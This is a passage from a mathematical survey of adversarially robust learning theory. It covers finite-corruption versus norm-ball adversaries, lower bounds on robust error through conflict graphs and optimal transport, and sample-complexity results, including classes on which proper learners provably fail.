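One can translate the stronger adversary into the older game by treating every possible assignment of alternatives to inputs as a separate rule. But if each of |X| inputs has k alternatives, this takes k^|X| rules, or about 10^301 for 1,000 inputs with two alternatives each. The running time of Mansour, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz's algorithm is polynomial in the number of rules, so the algorithm is too slow to be useful after the translation.

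The realistic order depends on the application. A camera with dead pixels loses the same pixels in every photograph, so a single rule describes the corruption well, whereas a spammer can tailor each message. Planning for the stronger adversary covers both cases, but as Feige and colleagues acknowledge, it may raise the error the learner must accept.

A weaker adversary's worst deletion can be harder to compute. Globerson and Roweis consider a variant in which the adversary must delete the same K features from all examples. An adversary that chooses separately for each example is stronger, but the learner can find its worst deletion for each one by sorting p numbers. With a shared choice, features that matter for one example may be useless for another, and Globerson and Roweis know of no efficient way to find the set whose deletion does the most harm overall. They can try every set of K features,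 but this is often impractical because K usually has to be around ten or more.

### How long a finite list can be

The definition requires k to be finite, which excludes little in practice. An adversary who deletes exactly K of p features has p choose K options. If a filter uses 1,000 words, there are 1,000 ways to delete one, 499,500 ways to delete two and about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to delete ten. In the experiment with handwritten digits, there are about 3.5 × 10^79 ways to choose 50 of the 784 pixels. Many of these produce the same image, because deleting a pixel that is zero changes nothing. But even if only 150 pixels are non-zero, about 4 × 10^40 different images remain.

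Rewording a message gives similar numbers. If each of 20 positions can hold any of ten interchangeable words, the message has 10^20 versions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Hanneke and Shaeiri mention adversarial prompts for large language models as a newer form of attack. If an attacker may append any 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, each prompt has about 10^94 alternatives.

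However, a long list is not always a problem. If a filter gives every word a score and adds the scores, the adversary can find the most damaging of the 10^20 rewordings by choosing the worst word at each position separately, which takes 200 look-ups. Sorting likewise finds the most damaging set of features to delete. Dekel and Shamir first wrote their training problem as a linear program with a separate constraint for every possible deletion, which required more than "p choose N" constraints per example. They then found a version whose total size is proportional to np. This version is exact if every feature has value 0 or 1 and approximate otherwise.

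These shortcuts depend on the classifier as well as the list. A neural network can respond to combinations of words, so the worst word at one position may depend on the words at all the others. Finding the worst rewording then becomes a search problem like the one inside the norm ball. If the list has no pattern to exploit, the learner has to check every item. The finite-list model is therefore most useful when k is small enough for that, or when the list has enough structure to make it unnecessary.

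The definition also sets no limit on how far an alternative may be from x. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, deleting a white pixel moves the image by 1 in the l-infinity norm, the greatest possible distance between two images.

Alternatives can also lie outside X. Dekel and Shamir describe a diagnosis system trained on patients who were given every test, then used on patients with some results missing. The adversary's corruption is to delete these results. If the hospital records a deleted result with a special mark, the record belongs to Z but not to X, and the learner can see that a result is missing. If the hospital records it as 0 instead, the record stays in X, but the missing result looks like a genuine 0.

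### Whether either model contains the other

Yin and colleagues describe the finite setting as "a weaker notion than the ℓ∞ attack". Attias and colleagues emphasise that their adversary needs no metric and can map an input into a different space. To make the comparison precise, we call a map V at least as strong as a map U if U(x) ⊆ V(x) for every x. Then R_U(h) ≤ R_V(h) for every classifier h, because the adversary with V can choose any corruption available to the adversary with U.

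Yin and colleagues are right about any list whose items all lie within distance r of x, but not about lists in general, as two examples show. In both, the threshold is at 0.5, the correct label is again 1 exactly when x ≥ 0.5, and r = 0.05.

In the first example, inputs are uniform on [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1]. A shift of 0.05 cannot move any input across the threshold, so the robust error in the ball model is 0. With the list {x, 1 − x}, the robust error is 1, the same as without the gap in the data.

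In the second example, inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. The list is {x, x − 2} if x is below 0.5 and {x, x + 2} otherwise. The adversary can move every input 40 times as far as the ball allows, but only away from the threshold, so the robust error is 0, compared with 0.1 in the ball model. A classifier can therefore be safe against distant corruptions and vulnerable to nearby ones, or the reverse.

A large enough ball covers any list of corruptions whose distances from the original input are bounded, but the guarantee over that ball may be impossible to achieve. Covering the deletion of a single pixel requires r = 1, and no classifier can recover the labels once r reaches 0.5, even though many classifiers remain accurate when one pixel is deleted.

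A finite list also cannot cover a ball of radius r > 0 when the inputs are continuous, because the ball contains infinitely many points, more than the k points in the list. A list could cover a ball of digital images, but it would be enormous. So over continuous inputs, neither model contains the other. The two coincide only when r = 0 and the list is {x}, which is ordinary learning.

Both models are special cases of a perturbation map U, which assigns each input x a set U(x) of allowed corruptions, with no restriction on the set's size or shape. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) requires only that U(x) is never empty, so that the adversary always has something to submit. It mentions both the l-infinity ball and the case where U(x) has at most k members. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*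 (Montasser, 2026) uses the same definition.

A general map also covers adversaries that fit neither model, such as one who can rotate photographs by any angle up to ten degrees. The chapter in *Dataset Shift* mentions another, who can multiply each feature by any factor between a minimum and a maximum instead of deleting it. This adversary has infinitely many options and can change larger features by larger amounts, so neither a finite list nor a single radius describes the allowed changes.

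When Z differs from X, we merge them into one space, keeping a separate copy of each, because U must map inputs to sets of inputs from the same space. D draws only from the copy of X. We define U(x) = ρ(x) for clean inputs and U(z) = {z} for corrupted ones, and make every classifier answer 0 on the copy of X. This does not affect the robust error, because no alternative lies in the copy of X. It also leaves the VC dimension d unchanged, because a class cannot shatter a set containing a point on which all its members agree. Any bound that depends only on d and holds for every U therefore applies to finite lists, even when the corrupted inputs look nothing like the clean ones.

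### The assumptions side by side

What the learner and the adversary know and when they act are the same in every version in the table. The entries for the ball assume continuous inputs and r > 0.

| | Ball model | Finite-corruption model | General map U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | Vectors of p numbers | Any objects | Any objects |
| Altered inputs | Same space as the clean inputs | Possibly a different space | Same space, after merging if necessary |
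| Alternatives per input | Infinitely many | At most k | Any number except zero |
| Distance from the original | At most r in every coordinate | No limit, and no distance needed | No limit, and no distance needed |
| Can the adversary leave x unchanged? | Always | Only if x is on its own list | Only if U(x) contains x |
| Possible origins of an altered input | All clean inputs within distance r | At most k in Feige and colleagues, no limit in Attias and colleagues | No limit |
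| If z is an alternative to x, is x one to z? | Always | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Convex set of alternatives | Yes | Only if the list has a single item | Not necessarily |
| Usual way to find the worst alternative | Gradient steps, or a formula for linear classifiers | Trying every item, or a shortcut if the list has structure | No general method |

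## The lowest error any classifier could reach

Some robust error may remain even if the learner knows the distribution D and the correct label of every clean input, and can use any classifier. If a positive and a negative input can both turn into the same corrupted input, a classifier that sees only the corrupted input cannot be right about both. The remaining error is a lower bound for every hypothesis class and training method. With two labels, the same argument gives its exact value in both models.

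### The conflict graph

Feige and colleagues derive the limit for finite lists. Two clean inputs with different labels *conflict* if their lists share a corrupted input. The *conflict graph* (they call it the interference graph) has a point for each clean input, weighted by its probability under D, and a line between each conflicting pair. Every line joins a positive input to a negative one, so the graph is *bipartite*.

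The adversary can make any classifier h err on at least one of two conflicting inputs, because h cannot answer both 1 and 0 at the corrupted input they share. So the inputs on which the adversary can make h err include at least one end of every line. A set with this property is a *vertex cover*. The robust error of h is the total weight of this set, so it is at least the weight of the lightest vertex cover.

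Conversely, any vertex cover S yields a classifier whose robust error is at most the weight of S. Given z, the classifier outputs the label shared by all possible origins of z outside S, or an arbitrary label if every origin is in S. The origins outside S share a label because two with different labels would conflict, and S would contain at least one of them. The classifier thus labels every input outside S correctly, whichever corruption the adversary picks. The lowest possible robust error therefore equals the weight of the lightest vertex cover.

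For example, suppose the positive inputs are a and b, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and the negative inputs are c and d, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. Input a conflicts with c, and b conflicts with both c and d. The cover {a, b} weighs 0.4, {b, c} weighs 0.5 and {c, d} weighs 0.6, and every other cover contains one of these. The lowest robust error is therefore 0.4, which the learner can reach by always answering 0. Without an adversary, the learner would make no mistakes. If a and c swapped probabilities, {b, c} would become the lightest cover, again with weight 0.4. The best classifier would then answer 1 on everything a can become and 0 on everything d can become.

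### The adversary's matching

This argument assumes that the classifier gives a definite answer to each input. To see whether random answers could do better, we need a strategy for the adversary. A *fractional matching* gives each conflict a non-negative weight, with the weights of the conflicts at any input adding up to at most that input's probability. When x is drawn, the adversary picks each conflict at x with probability equal to the conflict's weight divided by D(x), and submits the corrupted input that the conflict's two inputs share. With the remaining probability, it submits anything on x's list.

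For each conflict of weight y, the adversary then moves probability y from the positive side and y from the negative side to the shared input. If the learner predicts 1 on that input with probability q, its expected loss on these two portions is y(1 − q) + yq = y, whatever q is. The adversary can therefore force a loss at least as large as the total weight of the matching.

In the example, the adversary can put weight 0.3 on the conflict between a and c and weight 0.1 on the conflict between b and d. It turns a and c into one corrupted input and b and d into another. The first adds at least 0.3 to the learner's error, and the second adds at least 0.1. The total of 0.4 equals the weight of the cover {a, b}, so neither the adversary nor the learner can do better.

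In every bipartite graph, the largest fractional matching has the same total weight as the lightest vertex cover, by a theorem of König and Egerváry. To see why, we can picture each conflict as a pipe of unlimited capacity from a positive input to a negative one. A source feeds each positive input and a drain empties each negative input, each at a rate up to that input's probability. A flow through the pipes is a fractional matching. To stop the flow, we must shut off at least one end of every pipe, so the inputs we shut off form a vertex cover. The largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity we can shut off to stop it, which is the weight of the lightest vertex cover.

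The learner therefore gains nothing from randomness when it can use any classifier, though a mixture can help when the hypothesis class is limited. The adversary can fix its matching in advance without knowing the classifier, but it may need randomness. Suppose c has probability 0.4 and conflicts with a and b, which each have probability 0.2. One corrupted input is shared by a and c, and a different one by b and c. If the adversary always turns c into the input it shares with a, a learner that knows this has an error of only 0.2. If the adversary chooses between the two shared inputs at random, the learner's error is 0.4.

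For other losses too, the probabilities of answering correctly on two conflicting inputs add up to at most 1. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) finds the lowest cross-entropy under these constraints. For a single conflicting pair with equal weights, the minimum is ln 2 per input, reached by giving each label probability 1/2. Giving one label probability 1 results in the same 0–1 loss but infinite cross-entropy, because the other input's correct label then has probability 0.

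### Inference one input at a time

A computer can find the lightest cover in time polynomial in the number of clean inputs, but there are 2^784 black-and-white images with 784 pixels, so Feige and colleagues avoid computing the whole cover. Classifying a given z only requires determining which of its at most k origins are in the cover and what labels the others have.

Their algorithm first uses an existing method to find a nearly maximal matching, computing only the part near the inputs in question. It then decides whether an input belongs to the cover by exploring the conflict graph around it, up to a randomly chosen distance of at most ℓ steps. The decisions for different inputs are all consistent with a single valid cover. When D is uniform, the expected weight of this cover is at most 1 + 1/ℓ times the lowest possible error, so ℓ = 10 adds at most a tenth to that error, apart from a small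 probability that the matching method fails. The running time is polynomial in the logarithm of the number of inputs, and therefore in the number of pixels.

The algorithm's speed depends on the limit on origins, which gives each input at most k(k − 1) conflicts and so keeps the part of the graph around it small. The formula for the lowest error still holds in the ball model over continuous inputs, but the fast algorithm doesn't carry over because an input can have infinitely many conflicts.

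### Balls and optimal transport

In the ball model, two inputs with different labels conflict exactly when the distance between them is at most 2r. If they are that close, their midpoint lies in both balls. Conversely, if their balls share a point, both inputs are within r of that point and so within 2r of each other.

Continuous inputs require a continuous version of matching, which *optimal transport* provides. This branch of mathematics studies the cheapest way to move one probability distribution onto another. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, move the distribution of positive inputs onto that of negative inputs, assuming that both labels are equally likely. Moving probability from x to x′ is free if the two conflict and costs 1 per unit otherwise. If C is the lowest total cost, then

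lowest robust error = (1 − C)/2.

A transport plan pairs all the positive probability with all the negative probability. In the best plan, a fraction 1 − C of the pairs conflict, and the adversary can force one mistake in each conflicting pair. The theorem applies to balls and to any other perturbation map whose sets are closed, non-empty and don't suddenly expand as x moves. The altered inputs can also belong to a different space from the original ones. For finite spaces, Bhagoji and colleagues note that the theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem.

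Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof for balls. It uses a theorem by Strassen, which states that C is the largest possible value of

p₁(A) − p₀(A²ʳ),

where p₁ and p₀ are the distributions of positive and negative inputs, A is any closed set, and A²ʳ contains every point within 2r of A. A classifier that is always right about the positive inputs in A must give up every negative input within 2r of them. At r = 0, only identical inputs conflict, and the formula gives the lowest error of ordinary classification.

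We can now check the earlier examples against all classifiers, not only thresholds. For inputs uniform on [0, 1], a true threshold of 0.5 and r = 0.05, the best plan pairs each x between 0.4 and 0.5 with x + 0.1. These pairs cover a fifth of each class and add nothing to C, so C = 0.8 and the lowest error is 0.1. The threshold at 0.5 achieves this error, so no neural network can do better. With the list {x, 1 − x}, every input x conflicts with 1 − x, so C = 0 and no classifier has an error below 1/2.

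Bhagoji and colleagues also solve the case of two bell-shaped classes exactly. Suppose the inputs of the two classes have means μ and −μ, and the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A linear classifier is then optimal. The adversary's best plan moves each coordinate towards the other class by r, or by |μⱼ| if that is smaller, which gives

lowest robust error = Q( √( Σⱼ max(|μⱼ| − r, 0)² ) ),

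where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The adversary can completely erase any feature with |μⱼ| ≤ r.

For instance, let one coordinate have mean 2 and a hundred others have mean 0.2. Without an adversary, the best classifier uses all of them and has an error of 0.23%. At r = 0.2, its robust error is 10%, while the best robust classifier, which uses only the strong coordinate, has a robust error of 3.6%. However, the robust classifier's error on unaltered inputs is 2.3%, ten times that of the first classifier. The learner faces this trade-off even with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

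### The limit for image data

For a finite collection of images, the transport problem is a matching problem that standard software can solve. For each of three data sets, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes. For handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the lowest error in the l-infinity norm was almost always 0 until r reached 0.5, where the adversary can turn every image into the same grey. For CIFAR-10, the lowest error was above 0 only beyond r = 0.2, more than six times the standard radius of 8/255. For another pair of CIFAR-10 classes, Pydi and Jog found that the lowest error was still 0 at r = 40/255.

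So conflicts between the images in these data sets do not explain why trained networks make so many mistakes at 8/255. But an error of 0 on a finite collection is a weak result. If all images with different labels are more than 2r apart, the learner can avoid every mistake on the collection by memorising it and giving each altered image the label of the nearest original, but this rule may do badly on new images. Pydi and Jog acknowledge that the lowest error for the true distribution may be higher, since a few thousand photographs leave most of the space between them empty.

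To fill some of this space, they replaced each photograph with a cloud of noisy copies. For CIFAR-10 and an adversary who can move an image by a Euclidean distance of 3, the lower bound on error then rose from 0 to 0.25. The spread of the clouds was half the average distance between images of the two classes. The bound therefore applies to any classifier of these noisy images, but it does not show that natural photographs overlap as much.

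### More than two labels

With three or more labels, the conflict graph need not be bipartite, and a randomized classifier can do better than any deterministic one. Suppose three equally likely inputs have different labels and the corruption lists {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Each pair conflicts, so a deterministic classifier can be right on every corruption of at most one input, and its robust error is at least 2/3. But each corrupted input has only two possible origins. A classifier that chooses between their labels with equal probability is right half the time, so its robust error is 1/2.

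If all three lists also contained a common item, the adversary could always submit that item, and random answers would not help. The graph of pairs is the same in both cases, so it no longer determines the lowest error. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification ...*, therefore use a *hypergraph*, which also records larger groups of inputs with different labels that share a corruption. If q(x) is the probability that the classifier is right about x under the worst corruption, the highest possible robust accuracy is the solution of a linear program:

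maximise Σₓ D(x) q(x), with q(x) ≥ 0 and the sum of q over every recorded group at most 1.

Duality still holds in this form. *Robust Inference for Multiclass Classification* (2018) proves it for finite lists, where the adversary's best strategy solves the dual problem of covering the inputs with such groups. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) extends the transport version to K labels by moving K distributions together, and shows that the adversary can build its best attack from groups of at most K data points.

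However, the best deterministic classifier is NP-hard to find and may now have a higher error than the best randomized one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) shows that randomizing can reduce the error only if the hypergraph contains certain structures.

The three lists above have no counterpart among l-infinity balls. An l-infinity ball is an interval in each coordinate, and intervals that overlap in pairs always have a point in common, so three l-infinity balls that overlap in pairs also have a point in common. Random answers can still reduce the error when five inputs form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. For r = 0.5, suppose the inputs are at (0, 0), (0.9, 0.2), (1.1, 1.1), (0.2, 1.4) and (−0.5, 0.7), with labels 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. If all five are equally likely, a deterministic classifier has a robust error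 of at least 3/5, but random answers reduce it to 1/2.

These differences seem to matter little for image data at moderate radii. Dai and colleagues found about 3 million groups of three conflicting images and 10 million groups of four across all ten CIFAR-10 classes at a Euclidean radius of 3, but including them did not change their lower bound on the error. At small radii, this bound nearly equalled an upper bound for deterministic classifiers, so randomizing the answers could reduce the error only slightly. Trained networks were much further from the limit. With three CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial training could not get the error on the training images much below 0.6 at a radius where the lowest possible error on those images was close to 0.

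## How the number of corruptions enters the sample size

The lowest error in the previous section is for a learner that knows D and can use any classifier. In practice the learner has n examples and a hypothesis class H, and a proper learner usually makes a single call to RERM. As with ordinary ERM, this succeeds if robust training error and robust true error differ by at most ε/2 for every member of H. Whether the number of examples needed for this grows with k depends on H.

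### Finite classes

For a fixed classifier h, the robust loss on an example is a single number, 0 or 1, however many items U(x) contains. Its average over n independent examples behaves like any other average of zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, it differs from its expectation by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). A union bound over H then gives

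n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².

This is the formula for ordinary agnostic learning, and k does not appear in it. The realizable formula, ln(|H|/δ)/ε, also carries over. The earlier figures for a million classifiers at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 therefore still hold, with 369 examples in the realizable case and 15,292 in the agnostic case, whether U(x) is a list of two items or a ball with infinitely many points. For mixtures, Feige and colleagues give a bound of order log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴, also without k.

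Any class that a computer can represent with a fixed number of bits is finite, so in principle it always has a sample-size bound that doesn't depend on k, though that bound may be poor. A linear classifier with ten 32-bit weights belongs to a class of 2^320 members, for which the agnostic formula gives about 182,000 examples at the same ε and δ. For a network with a million such weights, it gives about 18 billion. Bounds based on the VC dimension can be much smaller and also cover infinite classes, but they depend on k.

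### Infinite classes and the factor log k

For an infinite class, we again count patterns, this time of robust losses. The lists of corruptions for n examples together contain at most nk points. A classifier's labels on these points determine its robust loss on every example, so there are at most as many loss patterns as labelings. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (enk/d)^d labelings of nk points.

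The *robust loss class* contains, for each h in H, the function that maps an example to the robust loss of h on it. If this class shatters n examples, all 2^n loss patterns occur, so

2^n ≤ (enk/d)^d, or equivalently n ≤ d log₂(enk/d).

Since log₂ u is at most u/2 + 0.1, setting u = n/d gives n ≤ 2d log₂(3k). The VC dimension of the robust loss class is therefore at most of order d log k. Montasser gives this proof and credits the result to Attias and colleagues.

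The table shows the results for d = 10. The second column is the largest n that satisfies the inequality. The third is an upper bound, for 100,000 examples, on the expected largest gap between robust training error and robust true error. It comes from the uniform convergence formula √(2 ln(2N)/n), where N is now the number of loss patterns on 2n examples.

| List length k | Largest n with 2^n ≤ (enk/d)^d | Gap with 100,000 examples |
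|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 116 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 189 | 0.064 |
| 2.6 × 10^23 | 856 | 0.114 |

The first row is ordinary learning, where the true VC dimension is 10, so the estimate (enk/d)^d is loose for short lists. Each doubling of k adds only slightly more than d to the second column. In the last row, the adversary deletes exactly ten of 1,000 words. No computer could go through that list for even one message, yet the guarantee on the gap is only about two and a half times as large as without an adversary. Long lists therefore require little extra data, provided the learner can carry out RERM.

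RERM needs on the order of (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² examples in the agnostic case. In the realizable case, Montasser's 2026 paper on bagging gives the order as d log(k)/ε, up to further logarithmic factors.

The first version of *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) had k log k in place of log k. One can get k log k by using a different classifier for each position in the list, which allows up to (en/d)^(dk) loss patterns. For d = 10 and k = 100, the largest possible n is then about 11,600 instead of 116. But the same classifier is used at every position, and counting its labels on all nk points together accounts for this. Montasser and colleagues had already reduced the dependence on k to roughly log k in 2019, but only with an improper learner. They did not know whether RERM could match this dependence, but the count above shows that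 it can.

These bounds are for the worst case among lists of a given length, and longer lists can even make learning easier. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme case, in which H contains every classifier on an infinite input space and each U(x) is the whole space. Every non-constant classifier then has robust loss 1 on every example, so only the two constant classifiers matter. If the problem is realizable, one example is enough to choose between them, even though d is infinite.

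### A class that no proper learner can learn

The bound d log k becomes infinite when U(x) is a ball over continuous inputs. Montasser and colleagues show that a better proof would not remove this problem for proper learners. They construct a class of VC dimension 1 and a perturbation map for which no proper learner succeeds, even with unlimited data in the realizable case. According to Montasser's thesis, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal gave the first example, in 2018, of a class with a small VC dimension and an arbitrarily complex robust loss class.

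The construction has one block for each whole number m. A block has 3m inputs whose sets U(x) do not overlap, and the correct label of every input is 1. For each choice of m inputs from the block, the class contains one classifier that fails on exactly those inputs. It fails on an input x by answering 0 at one point in U(x) other than x, which we call a trap. The classifier answers 1 everywhere except at its m traps, and no two classifiers share a trap. For m = 2, the block has six inputs and 15 classifiers, each with two traps.

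The ordinary VC dimension is 1 because the class cannot shatter any two points. If both points are traps of the same classifier, they always receive the same label. If they are traps of different classifiers, no classifier outputs 0 at both. If either point is not a trap, every classifier outputs 1 there. The robust losses vary much more, since for any m of the 3m inputs, some classifier fails on exactly those m.

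Let D be uniform over 2m of the inputs, and let the learner see m examples. One classifier has all its traps at the other m inputs, so its robust error is zero and the problem is realizable. The learner has to find this classifier, and the only useful information is which inputs appear in the sample. The labels don't help, because they are always 1 and every classifier in the block labels all 3m unaltered inputs correctly.

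Suppose the learner has seen s different inputs, where s is at most m. It must return a classifier that fails on m inputs, and its best choice is one that fails only on unseen inputs. If the 2m inputs of D were picked at random, each unseen input belongs to D with probability (2m − s)/(3m − s), which is at least 1/2. On average, then, at least m/2 of the m failures fall on inputs of D. Since D is uniform over its 2m inputs, the expected robust error is at least 1/4.

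This is an average over the possible choices of D, so for at least one of them the learner's expected robust error is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues deduce that for this D the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. RERM always finds a classifier with zero robust training error here, but many classifiers have that property, and the learner can't distinguish between them using the sample. An improper learner could predict 1 everywhere and never make a mistake, but the class doesn't contain that classifier.

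A learner with more than m examples may succeed on the block of size m, so a single block does not rule out proper learning. Montasser and colleagues therefore put blocks of every size into one class. They also make each classifier answer 0 on the unaltered inputs of all other blocks, so that the learner cannot succeed on one block by using a classifier from another. The VC dimension is still 1, as a check of the possible pairs of points shows. No sample size is enough for proper learning, because for every m the learner fails on some distribution over the block of size m.

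### What a proper learner pays as the lists grow

The traps have to fit into the sets U(x), and this connects the failure to k. Each input is among the m failures of C(3m − 1, m − 1) classifiers, since the other m − 1 failures can be any of the remaining 3m − 1 inputs. Each of these classifiers needs its own trap in U(x). If the list also contains x itself, it must have at least

k = C(3m − 1, m − 1) + 1

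items. For m = 2 this is 6, for m = 5 it is 1,002, and for m = 10 it is about 10 million.

The largest block that fits in a list has m = 3 for lists of 100 items, m = 6 for 10,000 items, and m = 8 for a million items. The binomial coefficient grows like 2^(2.76m), so for lists of k items the largest m is about 0.36 log₂ k. With that many examples, a proper learner can still have a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The number of examples it needs must therefore grow at least in proportion to log k, even though d = 1. Montasser and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their construction.

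For larger d, we can place d copies of a block on separate parts of the input space and let H contain every combination of one classifier per copy. The combined class has VC dimension d, and the lists do not get longer. The learner has to solve d separate problems, each needing its own examples, so the number of examples required grows to the order of d log k. At a fixed accuracy, this matches the upper bound for RERM, and no other way of choosing a member of H can improve on it for every class. The 2026 paper by Montasser removes the log k factor, but only with an improper learner.

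The upper bound on the VC dimension of the robust loss class is also nearly tight. Take m inputs, and let H contain a classifier for every subset of them, of any size. The robust losses then shatter all m inputs, and each list needs 2^(m−1) + 1 items, so lists of 100 items are long enough for m = 7. The VC dimension of H is still 1, so by Sauer's lemma the robust losses can shatter at most nine examples with lists of this length.

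### Balls, and how artificial the class is

The construction works with l-infinity balls. Montasser and colleagues carry it out with balls in a space of real-valued vectors, and they require only that the balls around the chosen inputs do not overlap and that each has room for the traps. A single coordinate is enough. If r = 0.1, the inputs can be 0, 1, 2, ..., and the interval around each one contains infinitely many points. Proper learning therefore fails in the ball model at every radius r > 0, not only with unusual lists.

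Limited precision does little to restrict the construction unless the input consists of very few numbers. If an input is a single 8-bit number and the adversary can shift it by up to eight levels, U(x) has 17 members and only blocks with m = 1 or 2 fit. Two such numbers give 289 members, enough for m = 4, and a colour image with 3,072 numbers places no practical limit on m.

The classifiers are very unnatural, however. Each answers 1 everywhere in its block's balls except at isolated points, the traps, where it answers 0. A random search over continuous inputs would hit a trap with probability zero, and gradients would be useless because the answer is constant around each trap. The ball model's adversary can still find the traps, since the definition of robust error lets it find any point in the ball.

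Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) show in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that proper learning can fail even when isolated mistakes are ignored. They count a classifier as wrong on x only if it mislabels more than a fixed fraction ρ of the ball around x (more than half of the ball when ρ = 0.5). For every ρ below 1, they construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn in this weaker sense.

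An easier target does not always help the learner either. In *tolerant* learning, the adversary can move an input by at most r, but the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best classifier in H against a larger radius, (1 + γ)r. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) prove that for balls in any number of dimensions, there is still a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn. They can learn every class of finite VC dimension by smoothing the output of RERM, which replaces the answer at each point with the majority answer in a small region around it. The smoothed classifier need not belong to H, but they call the method "almost proper" because the classifier stays close to a member of H.

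All these classes were constructed only to make proper learning fail. Montasser and colleagues left open whether it also fails for classes of neural networks that people use in practice. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite experiments on *robust overfitting*, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust training loss but worsens performance on new attacked inputs. These experiments are only weak evidence that networks share the problem. A class with very varied robust losses would be expected to overfit this way, but the overfitting could equally come from having too few examples for a class that RERM would eventually learn.

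### Where proper learning still works

For some simple classes, such as thresholds, RERM needs no more data than ERM, up to constant factors, whatever the perturbation map U. A threshold b fails on an example with label 1 if U(x) has a point below b, and on an example with label 0 if U(x) has a point at or above b. Only the lower and upper limits of U(x) matter, however many points lie between them. As b increases, failures can only appear on examples with label 1 and only disappear on examples with label 0. So no two examples can produce all four loss patterns, and the robust loss class has VC dimension 1, like the thresholds themselves.

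Intervals have d = 2. When U(x) is a ball on the line, whether an interval fails on an example depends only on where the interval's two ends lie relative to the ball's two ends. The number of loss patterns on n examples therefore grows only like n², and RERM works however many points U(x) contains.

With arbitrary lists, RERM can fail on intervals too. Suppose there are 3m inputs whose correct label is 0, and each subset of m inputs has its own point on the line, which is added to the lists of those m inputs. The empty interval, which answers 0 everywhere, has zero robust error. But after seeing m examples, RERM may return a short interval around the point for a subset of unseen inputs. This interval has zero robust training error but fails on a third of all inputs. The lists are as long as in the blocks, so the number of examples RERM needs again grows at least like log k, this time for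 a class that people use. A proper learner that prefers the empty interval whenever it fits the sample would avoid this mistake.

Hanneke and Shaeiri give a general condition under which some proper learner succeeds against every perturbation map. It uses the *projection number* q of a class, the smallest whole number, at least 2, with the following property. For every finite collection of classifiers from H, repeats allowed, some single member of H agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/q of the collection disagrees with it. In the realizable case, they obtain a proper learner that needs on the order of

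(qd log q + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, with no dependence on k. The learner runs RERM on many random parts of the sample and then looks for a member of H that follows the majority of the results, so it takes more than one call.

For thresholds, q = 2, because the majority vote of several thresholds is their median. For intervals, including the empty one, q = 3. Two is not enough, because the majority vote of [0, 3], [0, 1] and [2, 3] is 1 on two separate stretches, which no interval can match. In a block of the unlearnable class, q equals the number of classifiers. If the collection contains every classifier once, the majority vote is 1 everywhere. Only one classifier disagrees with it at each trap, but every classifier disagrees at some trap, so none matches the majority everywhere. This makes q 15 for m = 2 and about 30 million for m = 10, and q is infinite for the class that combines all the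 blocks.

Other conditions rule out isolated mistakes directly. Raman and colleagues call a set of perturbations *nice* for a class if every perturbed input lies in some small ball of fixed radius on which the classifier is constant. The ball need not be centred on the perturbed input, so the condition can hold even for points right next to the decision boundary. They show that l_p balls, which include l-infinity balls, are nice for linear classifiers. Under this condition, RERM trained against a somewhat larger set of perturbations succeeds in the tolerant sense. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) had used a similar condition called regularity. In its bound, the dimension that governs the robust losses is of order dp, up to a logarithmic factor, where p is the number of coordinates. Both proofs replace the ball with a finite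 set of points, and the logarithm of that set's size replaces log k.

Replacing the worst case with a smoother measure of failure also helps. Suppose the loss on an example is the fraction of perturbations that h mislabels, divided by ρ and capped at 1. This loss rises gradually to 1 as the mislabelled fraction grows to ρ, unlike the all-or-nothing rule in Raman and colleagues' negative result. Raman and colleagues prove that minimising the smoother loss on the sample works for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of perturbations, with roughly d/(ρ²ε²) examples.

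The proof relies on the fraction of mislabelled perturbations being an average over perturbations g rather than a maximum. For each fixed g, the functions h(g(x)) have no greater Rademacher complexity than an ordinary class of VC dimension d, and averaging over g cannot increase it. Turning the fraction into a loss then multiplies the complexity by at most a constant of order 1/ρ. The complexity has no such bound if the average is replaced by a maximum over infinitely many perturbations.

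The same paper gives a guarantee for RERM on any class with finite VC dimension. With roughly d/(ρ²ε²) examples, RERM returns a classifier that mislabels at most a fraction ρ of the permitted perturbations on all but a fraction ε + R of inputs, where R is the lowest robust error in H. The fraction of perturbations can be measured under any fixed probability distribution. In the unlearnable class, RERM easily satisfies the guarantee under the uniform distribution on the ball because the traps have zero volume, but an adversary who can search the whole ball will still find them.

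## Learning with an ordinary learner as the tool

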